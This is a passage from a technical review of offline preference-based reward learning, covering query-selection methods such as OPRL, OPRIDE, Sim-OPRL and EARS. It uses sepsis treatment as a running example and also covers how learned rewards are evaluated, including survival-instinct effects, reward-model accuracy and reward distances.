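In offline learning, there is a reason not to ask about what the model is least sure of. That is often rare treatments, which a pessimistic policy avoids whatever doctors think of them. If the records barely show what a drug does, learning how much doctors value its effects won't change the policy. But a learner that asks only about routine care can't find out which of the less common treatments are worth choosing.

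Pace and colleagues deal with this conflict by separating uncertainty about the reward from uncertainty about the effects of actions. Comparisons reduce only uncertainty about the reward, so the learner should ask for them where that uncertainty is high and avoid treatments whose effects are unclear. How closely it can follow this rule depends on whether it can show people segments from the records, trajectories from a learned simulator, or invented outcomes.

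### Questions about recorded segments

Shin and colleagues ask only about recorded behaviour. Their method, OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning), has five steps:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments and form random pairs.
2. Ask a person about a few of the pairs and train seven reward models on the answers, each from a different starting point.
3. Predict the answer for every other pair with all seven models, and score each pair by how useful its answer would be.
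4. Ask about the pair with the highest score, add the answer to the data and train the models further. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the questions run out.
5. Use the finished reward model to train an offline policy in the usual way.

Shin and colleagues tried two scores for step 3. *Disagreement* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of models that predict the person will prefer the first segment. A four-to-three split scores 0.245, and a unanimous prediction scores zero. *Information gain* is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right:

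$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i).$$

$p_i$ is model $i$'s probability that the first segment is preferred, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_i$ over the $M$ models. $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty.

| Probabilities from the models | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half give 0.95, half give 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Half give 0.51, half give 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
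| Half give 0.95, half give 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 |

Disagreement depends only on how the models' votes split, not on how confident each model is. When the votes are split, a pair scores as high if every model is nearly undecided as it does if every model is confident. When all the models vote the same way, the pair scores zero, even if their confidence differs.

The cruder score still did better on three of the five main test tasks. Shin and colleagues picked these tasks because policies trained on uninformative rewards did badly on them. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. The answers to the comparisons came from the true reward, and each figure averages three runs.

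| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The small maze took only 15 questions, five of them random, according to the paper's text, although the caption of its results table implies 10. On the traffic task, random pairs gave the best policy.

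The methods' relative performance depends on the details of the experiment. When Shin and colleagues gave less weight to the best and worst of the three runs, disagreement's lead over random pairs on the small maze shrank to 96.2 against 89.5. With a different offline algorithm, CQL, random pairs scored 87.0 on the same maze, disagreement only 54.8 and information gain 100.4. The number of random questions at the start also matters. On the running robot, disagreement helped most after 50 random questions and less after 25 or 100. The researchers suggest that 25 answers are too few for the models' disagreements to be very informative, and that 100 are already enough to train a good reward model.

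Comparisons between recorded segments can teach a policy behaviour that no recording shows in full. In one dataset, a simulated robot moved between random points in an open maze, and no segment contained a complete anticlockwise lap. One of the researchers compared segments with such laps in mind, and the trained policy circled the maze indefinitely. The reward model had learned to score pieces of a lap, and the offline algorithm joined them.

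A second dataset came from random control of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was upright and in view for about 23 of every 200 steps in the recordings, compared with 111 under a policy trained to balance it. It spun anticlockwise for 72 steps in the recordings and 190 under a policy trained to spin it that way. In both datasets, though, the recordings already contained all the movements the policies needed to combine.

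### Information about the reward or about the best policy

On OPRL's traffic task, reward models trained on disagreement queries predicted 88 per cent of new comparisons correctly after ten rounds, against 84 per cent for random queries, but the resulting policy scored 21 points lower. Chance may explain part of this result, since there were only three runs. But a reward model can also become more accurate without improving the policy, because much of what there is to learn about a reward does not affect which policy is best.

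*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that developed FB-PbRL) gives an example where learning more about the reward doesn't improve the policy. Two actions end the run immediately, each with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. Two other actions have a known reward of zero and lead to states with high returns. A learner that chooses comparisons to reduce its uncertainty about the reward will ask people to compare the first two actions, even though a good policy would never take either.

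OPRIDE also chooses among recorded segments, but it looks for disagreement about value. For each of several reward models, it trains a value function with an offline algorithm. It then asks about the two segments with the largest

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ come from two of the reward models. Suppose $V_i$ puts the segments at 8 and 3, while $V_j$ puts them at 4 and 6. The score is $|4-(-3)| = 7$, and the two functions disagree about which segment is better. If $V_j$ put them at 5 and 0, the score would be zero. The functions would then differ only by a constant, which a comparison could not settle anyway.

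Value is a better basis than reward for choosing comparisons because it includes what the agent can still achieve later. Offline algorithms such as implicit Q-learning give more weight to the better actions in the dataset when they estimate value. Uncertainty about a reward that no good policy would collect therefore has little effect on the score.

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with only ten comparisons per task. They report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE over ten tasks, although the individual scores they list average 67.3. OPRL averaged 30.4. IDRL, a 2021 method that also chooses comparisons to help find the best policy, averaged 57.0, so most of the gap between OPRL and OPRIDE seems to come from choosing comparisons for that purpose, and less from OPRIDE's particular formula.

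An older method scored higher than OPRIDE on five of the full set of 24 tasks. On a basketball task, IDRL reached 82.7 and OPRIDE 61.4. LiRE, the ranked-list method, averaged 60.5 on the ten main tasks without looking for contested pairs.

The benefit of asking for more comparisons soon becomes small. On a hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50 with 10 comparisons, 76 with 20, 79 with 30 and 80 with 100.

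### OPRIDE's discount adjustment

When the offline algorithm uses the learned reward, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor $\gamma$ at the steps where the value functions disagree most. This factor multiplies the next state's value in the target for $Q$, so a next state with an estimated value of 10 adds 9.9 to the target with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 7 with $\gamma = 0.7$. An overestimate of that value therefore raises the target less. In a test on four tasks, lowering $\gamma$ to 0.7 for the most uncertain 30 per cent of steps worked best.

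Lowering $\gamma$ for uncertain actions is pessimistic only if future value is positive. If the next state is worth −10, a lower $\gamma$ raises the target from −9.9 to −7 and makes the uncertain action look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. But comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the level of the reward, so anyone using the adjustment has to set that level carefully.

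The next table separates the effect of the adjustment from the effect of the questions. It averages the scores that Yang and colleagues report for seven tasks. The first row uses the uncertainty penalty from Provable Data Sharing, which subtracts the penalty from the reward itself.

| Choice of questions | Protection against reward errors | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Penalty on uncertain rewards | 46.6 |
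| Random | Lower discount factor | 58.1 |
| Disagreement about the reward | Lower discount factor | 56.8 |
| OPRIDE | Lower discount factor | 83.5 |

With the adjustment in place, asking for comparisons on which reward models disagree was no better than asking for random ones. Asking for the comparisons OPRIDE selects added about 25 points. Much of that gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, on which every other combination scored below 30.

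OPRIDE's main theoretical guarantee covers a learner that can run its candidate policies and ask for comparisons between the resulting trajectories. If the learner can ask only about recorded segments, the guarantee has an extra term that depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy. This term shrinks with more recordings but not with more comparisons.

### Questions about simulated trajectories

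A learned simulator offers a way round that limit. The recordings show what actions lead to, so a learner can fit a model of the transitions and use it to generate trajectories that nobody recorded. Pace and colleagues do this in Sim-OPRL:

1. Fit five transition models to different random samples of the records, and use their average as the simulator.
2. Train five reward models on the comparisons collected so far.
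3. For each reward model, train the policy that would be best in the simulator if that model were right. Subtract a penalty wherever the transition models disagree.
4. Run each policy ten times in the simulator. Among pairs of trajectories from different policies, find the pair whose answer the reward models disagree about most.
5. Ask a person about that pair, add the answer to the data and go back to step 2.

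When the questions run out, the method trains a final policy with penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

Step 3 is optimistic about the reward because it uses each reward model's ratings unadjusted, even when only one of the five rates a treatment highly. If that model is wrong, the doctor's answer will help to correct it. The step is pessimistic about transitions because no answer can correct errors in the transition model. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward for raising a sepsis patient's blood pressure early and another gives a high reward for avoiding excess fluid. Their policies will treat patients differently, and the doctor will compare a simulated stay under each. The penalty keeps both policies away from barely tested options, such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients.

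Pace and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall, which adds a transition term to a reward term, differs between OPRL and Sim-OPRL. Without constants and logarithms, the two versions are

$$\text{OPRL:}\quad \frac{H R_{\max}\,C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}, \qquad\qquad \text{Sim-OPRL:}\quad \frac{H R_{\max}\,C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_p}}.$$

The transition term comes first in each. It depends on the number of recorded steps $N_o$, the task length $H$, the largest possible return $R_{\max}$, and $C_T$, which is large when the records cover the best policy poorly. In the reward term, $N_p$ is the number of comparisons and, as before, $\kappa$ is large when some comparisons have near-certain answers. $\alpha$ is 1 for random queries and at most 1 for disagreement queries.

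$C_R$ appears only in the bound for OPRL. It measures the uncertainty about comparisons involving the best policy's trajectories, relative to the uncertainty about recorded pairs. If good treatment looks unlike anything in the records, its value could remain unclear even after doctors had compared every recorded pair, so $C_R$ can be very large.

Sim-OPRL avoids this factor through its choice of candidates. Its reward term concerns the policy that is best in the pessimistic simulator under the true reward. If the true reward is among those that still fit the answers, this policy is one of the candidates in step 3. The method always asks about the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so the uncertainty about that pair is an upper bound on the uncertainty about this policy. Each answer that reduces the pair's uncertainty also lowers the bound.

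This argument requires the full set of plausible rewards, and that set must have exactly the right width. In practice, the method uses five networks, and the true reward may not resemble any of them. Poor records also still weaken the guarantee, because $C_T$ remains in the first term.

The bound also explains the earlier result that the number of comparisons grows with $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall and $\epsilon_T$ is the part due to the transitions. The reward term, $\kappa/\sqrt{N_p}$, can be at most $\epsilon-\epsilon_T$, so $N_p$ must be at least $\kappa^2/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. Strictly, the shortfall can be smaller than $\epsilon_T$. Pace and colleagues give an example in which a cautious learner with the true reward picks an action worth 0.4 over one worth 0.8, because the records leave the better action's effects unclear. A learner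 that is also unsure of the reward rates both actions at zero and might pick the better one by luck, which a hospital could not plan on.

### How many comparisons Sim-OPRL needs

The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for PbOP, which runs its policies in the real environment and collects comparisons of the results. The figures are averages over six experiments, and the true reward determined the answer to each comparison.

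| Task | OPRL with disagreement | Sim-OPRL | Real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In Star MDP, a problem with five states, every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing recordings reveals little about how bad it is. Sim-OPRL can simulate a trajectory that avoids the state and include it in a query. The saving was smaller on the next three tasks, at 23 to 30 per cent.

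In the sepsis simulator, the closest test to the hospital problem, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as OPRL. The simulator is much simpler than the real records, with 1,440 possible states and three treatments that are either on or off. Its 10,000 recorded episodes came from a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10 per cent of the time, and doctors' records are unlikely to be so close to the best treatment. Even in this easier setting, learning without real interaction took 225 comparisons instead of 75.

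Pace and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time on Star MDP. Performance dropped when they ignored uncertainty about the transitions, whether in choosing the final policy or in generating the simulated queries. Simply moving an interactive method into a learned simulator makes the second of these mistakes. Performance also dropped when they asked about any two candidate policies instead of the two most contested.

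The quality of the recordings mattered about as much as the choice of comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons were needed to reach the same target on the running robot with each of three sets of recordings.

| Recorded behaviour | Random pairs | OPRL with disagreement | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Medium | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Medium and expert | 47 | 45 | 30 |

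Choosing questions at random took 47 comparisons with the best recordings, slightly fewer than Sim-OPRL needed with the worst. A hospital might therefore gain as much by adding records from better-run wards as by choosing questions more cleverly.

Higher-quality data stops helping when the trajectories are too similar. On Star MDP, perfectly optimal data made the reward harder to learn because every trajectory was the same, leaving nothing to compare. The transition and reward models were most accurate with data of intermediate quality. But as with OPRL on the traffic task, the most accurate models didn't always give the best policy, because accuracy matters most in the states a good policy reaches.

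Sim-OPRL also takes more computing than OPRL, because each round requires training a new policy for every reward model before anyone can answer the next question. For the sepsis simulator, Pace and colleagues therefore collected answers in batches of 100, so most questions in a batch were chosen without using the answers to the others.

### Questions about imagined outcomes

EARS, a method Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in September 2026, describes each trajectory by a few totals. Because the totals are invented, it needs neither recordings nor a simulator to learn a reward.

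The method begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. Given a short description of the task and a list of what the environment can measure, they choose a small set of features and write each one as a Python function. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a whole run. For example, in a pandemic task with lockdown levels from 0 to 4 and 192 steps in a run, the lockdown total can range from 0 to 768.

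EARS then draws totals at random from these ranges and forms pairs that differ in at most two features. One question might be whether a lockdown total of 200 with 1 per cent of people critically ill is better than a total of 500 with 0.2 per cent. The answers determine a weight for each feature, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of that step's features.

Many of these outcomes could never happen. In a severe epidemic, for example, no policy could keep shops open and hospitals empty. But if the reward is a weighted sum, the answer still shows how people trade one feature against the other. Because the question involves no policy and no transitions, the conflict between exploration and caution doesn't arise until someone has to train a policy on the finished reward.

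EARS picks the most contested pair from a large number of candidates. The version for error-free answers considers every set of weights that fits the answers so far, and calculates the smallest and largest difference in return they allow. If the difference could be anything from −2 to 5, the pair scores 7, the width of the range, because either answer is still possible. If it could be anything from 1 to 10,000, the pair scores zero, because the answer depends only on the sign of the difference, which is already known even though the size is very uncertain.

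Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. Both methods used the same description of the goals, written in the style of a careful member of the public. In EARS, a language model used that description to answer the questions. They tested both methods in Pan and colleagues' simulators of insulin dosing, a pandemic and traffic, with two true rewards for each simulator. They scored the resulting reward functions with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true reward.

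On the insulin task, EARS scored 0.85 and prompting 0.27 when the true reward was based on health risk. The scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.79, when the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. On the pandemic task that ignores the politics of tightening rules early, EARS scored 0.74 and prompting 0.68.

On traffic, prompting did about as well as EARS or better. When the true reward was the average speed of all vehicles, both methods were nearly perfect (0.95 for EARS and 0.94 for prompting). A language model can write that formula in one line, so comparisons can add little. When the reward also covered safe distances and smooth driving, prompting scored 0.27 and EARS about zero.

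A more precise description didn't always make prompting work well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model read the true reward's code and describe it in detail, including the trade-offs. With this description, prompting scored a perfect 1.00 on the average-speed task, where EARS scored 0.97. On the insulin task based on health risk, prompting scored only 0.21, while EARS scored 0.84. EARS called the language model far more often, because each comparison was decided by a majority vote of three answers.

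In a separate experiment, the true reward determined the answers. With 2,000 of these comparisons, EARS scored 0.71 on the insulin task based on cost, below the 0.79 that prompting achieved with the ordinary description. Even so, the EARS scores in this experiment may be too high. The true reward applies to real trajectories, so the researchers first had to fit a version of it that could be applied to imagined totals. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories on which they then tested the learned rewards. The experiments with a language model as the judge don't have this problem.

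EARS needed fewer comparisons than a reward model trained on real trajectories, but that model was a weak baseline. Its network took a whole trajectory as one input, and an insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps. Reward models usually score each step separately, which leaves them far less to learn. EARS tended to match or outperform a model that received only totals from real trajectories.

The scores depended heavily on the choice of features. When the researchers skipped the conversation and drew totals for all the raw measurements instead, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the insulin task based on health risk, and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the one based on cost. Many of the measurements were irrelevant, and the reward models disagreed about those too, so the questions were about differences that didn't matter. OPRIDE describes much the same failure in its example of the two useless actions.

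### Whether people can answer these questions

Nearly all the answers in these experiments came from a formula or a language model. The main exception is a test of OPRIDE on five Atari games, for which Yang and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, and OPRIDE had the highest score on all five. On Breakout it scored 257, compared with 154 for IDRL and 126 for OPRL. This suggests people can answer OPRIDE's questions well enough to be useful, at least about clips from recorded games.

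Comparisons that reward models disagree on may be harder for people than for a simulated judge. In OPRL's main tests, the simulated judge always chose the segment with the higher return, however small the difference. Reward models often disagree on pairs that are nearly equal, and a doctor comparing such a pair might answer almost at random. Choosing comparisons by disagreement could then lose some of its advantage over choosing them at random, and tests with a perfect judge would not show this loss.

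Another difficulty with simulated trajectories is that doctors may notice that a simulated patient doesn't behave like a real one. A mistake in the simulator does limited harm to the reward model if doctors compare the patients' final condition, because recovery is better than death even when the drug could not have caused it. But if they compare the quality of care, they have to decide whether to trust the simulated result or their own knowledge of the drug, and the comparison given to the reward model doesn't record which they relied on.

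A simulated patient also has only the variables in the model. In the sepsis simulator, these are heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood sugar, whether the patient has diabetes and which treatments the patient is receiving. A doctor reviewing a real hospital stay would also expect notes, scans and laboratory results. But Pace and colleagues point out that simulated patients have no privacy to protect, so a hospital could consult outside experts without showing them real records.

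With EARS, people still have to judge the same trade-offs that designers face when they write a reward by hand, though making separate choices may be easier than naming a weight. People may also refuse to accept an impossible outcome, or add an explanation that makes it possible without saying so, and judge that version instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such outcomes, and propose a study with experts in each field to find out.

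## Testing a learned reward when the policy cannot be tried out

A researcher with a simulator can check a learned reward by training a policy on it, running the policy and adding up the true reward. A hospital has neither a simulator nor the true reward, so it has to rely on benchmark results, checks of the reward model and estimates from old records. Each of these methods can make a bad reward look good.

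### Benchmarks that a wrong reward can pass

Shin and colleagues audited 17 datasets in D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and found that policies often perform well without informative rewards. The table shows results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by high returns. The constant reward is the dataset's average reward, given at every step. Each figure is the policy's average true return over three runs, and the words in brackets describe the recorded behaviour.

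| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium) | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper (random) | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Running robot (medium) | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Running robot (random) | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Larger maze (many destinations) | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic (random) | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

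AWR weights each recorded action by $e^{(R-V)/\beta}$, where $R$ is the return that followed, $V$ is the average return from that state and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, $R = V = 0$, so every action has a weight of 1 and the algorithm imitates the data. Imitation works on the medium hopper data because the recorded policy already hopped fairly well. In the maze data, a ball travels to randomly chosen places, so a policy that imitates the data does not learn to go to the goal in particular.

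A constant reward can do better than imitation if recordings end at different times. A hopper recording stops when the robot falls. At 1 point per step, a run of 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points and one that ends in a fall after 200 steps earns 200, so AWR favours the actions that kept the robot upright. A negative constant would make it favour falling instead. The higher total for longer runs probably explains why the constant reward did better than a reward of zero on both hopper datasets.

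How well a dataset tests a reward model also depends on the algorithm. On recordings of the running robot at many stages of its training, AWR scored 4,138 with the true reward and 3,830 with every reward set to zero. CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, scored 5,603 and −512. This dataset is therefore a poor test of a reward model with AWR but a demanding one with CQL.

Normalised scores can also mislead. In Shin and colleagues' tests of OPRL on the running robot with random data, the random policy's return of −285.8 counts as 0 and the true reward's return of 11.0 counts as 100. On that scale, a policy trained with every reward set to zero scores 80. The learned rewards' scores of 96.1 and 113.7 are therefore a small improvement for a robot that earns thousands of points when it learns from better recordings.

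### The survival instinct

Policies trained on wrong rewards can outperform imitation. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms on D4RL and on simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. On the hopper task, the resulting policies often beat the recorded behaviour and imitation, and kept the robot upright for longer. Some beat policies trained on the true reward.

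Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. A pessimistic algorithm assumes low rewards where it has no data, so it favours actions that lead to long stretches of recorded experience. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, and that negating them gives the hopper −0.5 at every step. A run of 1,000 steps totals −500. A run that ends in a fall after 200 steps totals −100, but a fully pessimistic algorithm adds −1 for each of the 800 missing steps, making the total −900. The algorithm therefore favours staying upright, even though the reward penalises every step.

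The result depends on how the data record a fall. If they marked it as the end of the task, with no reward after it, the run that fell early would keep its −100 and look better than the full run. Li and colleagues removed these end markers from the data for hopper and a walking robot when they trained on wrong rewards.

The theorem assumes that the recordings cover the best policy and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough. It also requires a "positive data bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the recordings and scores well on the wrong reward must also score well on the true one. Expert recordings meet this condition because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Recordings of poor behaviour can also meet it if someone stopped each one after a serious mistake.

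The effect disappears without this bias. Every recording of the running robot lasts 1,000 steps, whether it runs well or badly, and in most cases policies trained on wrong rewards did no better there than imitation. When the recordings of the hopper and the walking robot came from many different policies, the learner could stay within the data in many ways, and the true reward generally gave better results than wrong ones. A more varied dataset can therefore make an offline learner more sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

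*OPRIDE*, whose method queries disagreements over value, repeats the test on seven Meta-World tasks. The table combines these results with the scores that Yang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for learned rewards on the same tasks. Each learned reward used ten comparisons.

| Source of the reward | Average over seven tasks | Pushing task |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 12.2 | 10.6 |
| Negated true reward | 17.8 | 4.6 |
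| Preference Transformer | 26.9 | 16.7 |
| Random numbers | 36.2 | 34.4 |
| Zeros | 36.7 | 57.5 |
| IDRL | 45.7 | 30.7 |
| OPRIDE | 60.2 | 59.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms wrong rewards on most tasks. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the data, since noisy recordings of a scripted controller made up all of Li and colleagues' dataset but only 5 per cent of their own. On average, rewards from OPRL and Preference Transformer led to worse policies than all-zero rewards did, so a reward learned from ten comparisons can be worse than no reward. On the pushing task, even OPRIDE was only 1.6 points ahead of all-zero rewards.

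### A safety benefit and a flaw in evaluation

Li and colleagues see the survival instinct as a possible safety feature. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a pessimistic learner will rarely leave them, whatever the reward. They tested this by deleting every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and running two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The algorithms performed about as well as the best specialised safety method for each task, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

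Deleting unsafe steps would be harder in intensive care. The sickest patients are in danger under every recorded treatment, so deleting their records would leave no data for learning how to treat them. Familiar treatments can also be harmful. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour the wrong behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

For evaluation, the survival instinct is a flaw, because a high score may owe little to the reward model. Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias of a dataset by training with all three wrong rewards and taking the lowest true return, $J_{\text{wrong}}$. If $J^*$ is the best possible return, the measure is

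$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - J_{\text{wrong}},\,0\}}.$$

With $J^* = 100$, the measure is 1.1 if the worst policy scores 10, and 5 if it scores 80. It is infinite if policies trained on wrong rewards do as well as the best policy. Calculating it requires running the policies, so it is a tool for people who build benchmarks. But a hospital could train one policy on its learned reward and another with every reward set to zero, then check how often their recommendations agree. If they nearly always agree, the doctors' comparisons have contributed little.

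### Accuracy on new comparisons

The simplest check of the reward model is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many the model predicts correctly. This needs no simulator, but it doesn't reliably show how well the policy will perform. The table shows results from Shin and colleagues' kitchen task. Two of the methods use *dropout*, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of one network instead of training seven networks.

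| How the method chose comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 97.8% | 79.6 |
| Disagreement, seven networks | 98.6% | 105.0 |
| Information gain, seven networks | 98.4% | 158.8 |
| Information gain, dropout | 98.6% | 65.4 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 99.0% | 48.5 |

The most accurate reward model led to the worst policy. The accuracies are close together and each score averages only three runs, so the order could be partly due to chance. On the larger maze, though, choosing pairs by information gain instead of at random raised accuracy from 69 to 82 per cent but barely changed the policy scores.

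Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why a reward model that does well on a test set can still lead to a bad policy. The test set measures the model's accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the reward moves the policy away from such data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution, a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. It also proves that, for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a very bad policy.

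A choice between two treatments illustrates both parts of the theorem. Treatment A has a reward of 1 and treatment B has a reward of 0, and doctors choose B once in 1,000 cases. A reward model correctly predicts 1 for A but predicts 1.1 for B. Its average error over the recorded decisions is 0.0011, yet a policy that maximises the predicted reward always chooses B and earns 0 instead of 1.

The model can rank B above A only if its errors on the two treatments add up to more than 1, which would make its average error on these records more than 0.001. An average error below 0.001 therefore guarantees the right choice here. If doctors had chosen B only once in 10,000 cases, the error would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee this, so someone who knows only the average error cannot tell whether it is low enough.

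Pessimism helps if B is rare enough for the penalty to rule it out. But the sepsis records contain about 250,000 decisions, so a treatment chosen in one in 1,000 of them would appear about 250 times, and a mildly pessimistic algorithm might accept it. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

### Distances between reward functions

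Another approach compares the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that trying out a policy can miss a faulty reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent still chooses A and passes the test. If A later becomes unavailable, as a drug might during a shortage, the agent chooses C, the worst option.

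Subtracting one reward from the other would not give a useful distance, because rewards that differ only in scale or potential shaping have the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. Any potential added to $R$ cancels out of this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

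$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the distance ignores scale, constant shifts and shaping. This suits rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons often leave all three undetermined. Ignoring a constant shift is safe in the endless tasks that the theory assumes, but not for hospital stays, because they vary in length.

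Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return the learned reward can cost. If the chosen transitions cover the best policies with a constant $K$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. With $K = 1$, $\lVert R\rVert_2 = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a distance of 0.1 (a correlation of 0.98), the bound is 160. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the guarantee is weak. Poor coverage increases $K$, which weakens the bound further.

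Even with recorded data, EPIC draws the two states of a transition separately, so it may compute rewards for impossible transitions, such as a patient going from septic shock to full health in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions so unlike its training data. The EPIC distance may then reflect errors that would never affect a policy.

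STARC distances use the environment's real transitions instead, and Skalse and colleagues prove that these distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. An offline user would have to estimate the transitions from the records. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance of 0 means nearly the same ranking of policies and 1 means nearly the opposite, but that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a distance of 0.4 is a poor result.

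All of these distances compare the learned reward with a true reward, which a hospital does not have. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is a reference reward trained on a much larger set of human labels. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.15 of the reference, the learned reward is within 0.20 of the true reward. The other is to train reward models with different methods or data and see which ones cluster, since a result that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But models that share a mistake, such as penalising vasopressors, would also cluster.

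### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs no true reward, because it compares the reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's. If $P$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count pairs tied in only one of the rankings.

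*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, and the accuracy here is five out of six, or 83 per cent. The coefficient therefore has the same weakness as accuracy on new comparisons when the ranked trajectories are unlike those of the new policy.

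Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Sepsis patients arrive in very different conditions, so a potential that depends on the patient's initial state could reverse the order of two returns and lower the coefficient, even though it does not change which policy is optimal. Doctors could avoid this by ranking patients who were about equally ill on admission.

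Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tested the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty, the grid task in which many practitioners had designed faulty rewards. They used an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories to choose the better of two reward functions. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they chose the one that led to better policies 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and a chart of the rankings raised it to 95 per cent. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone.

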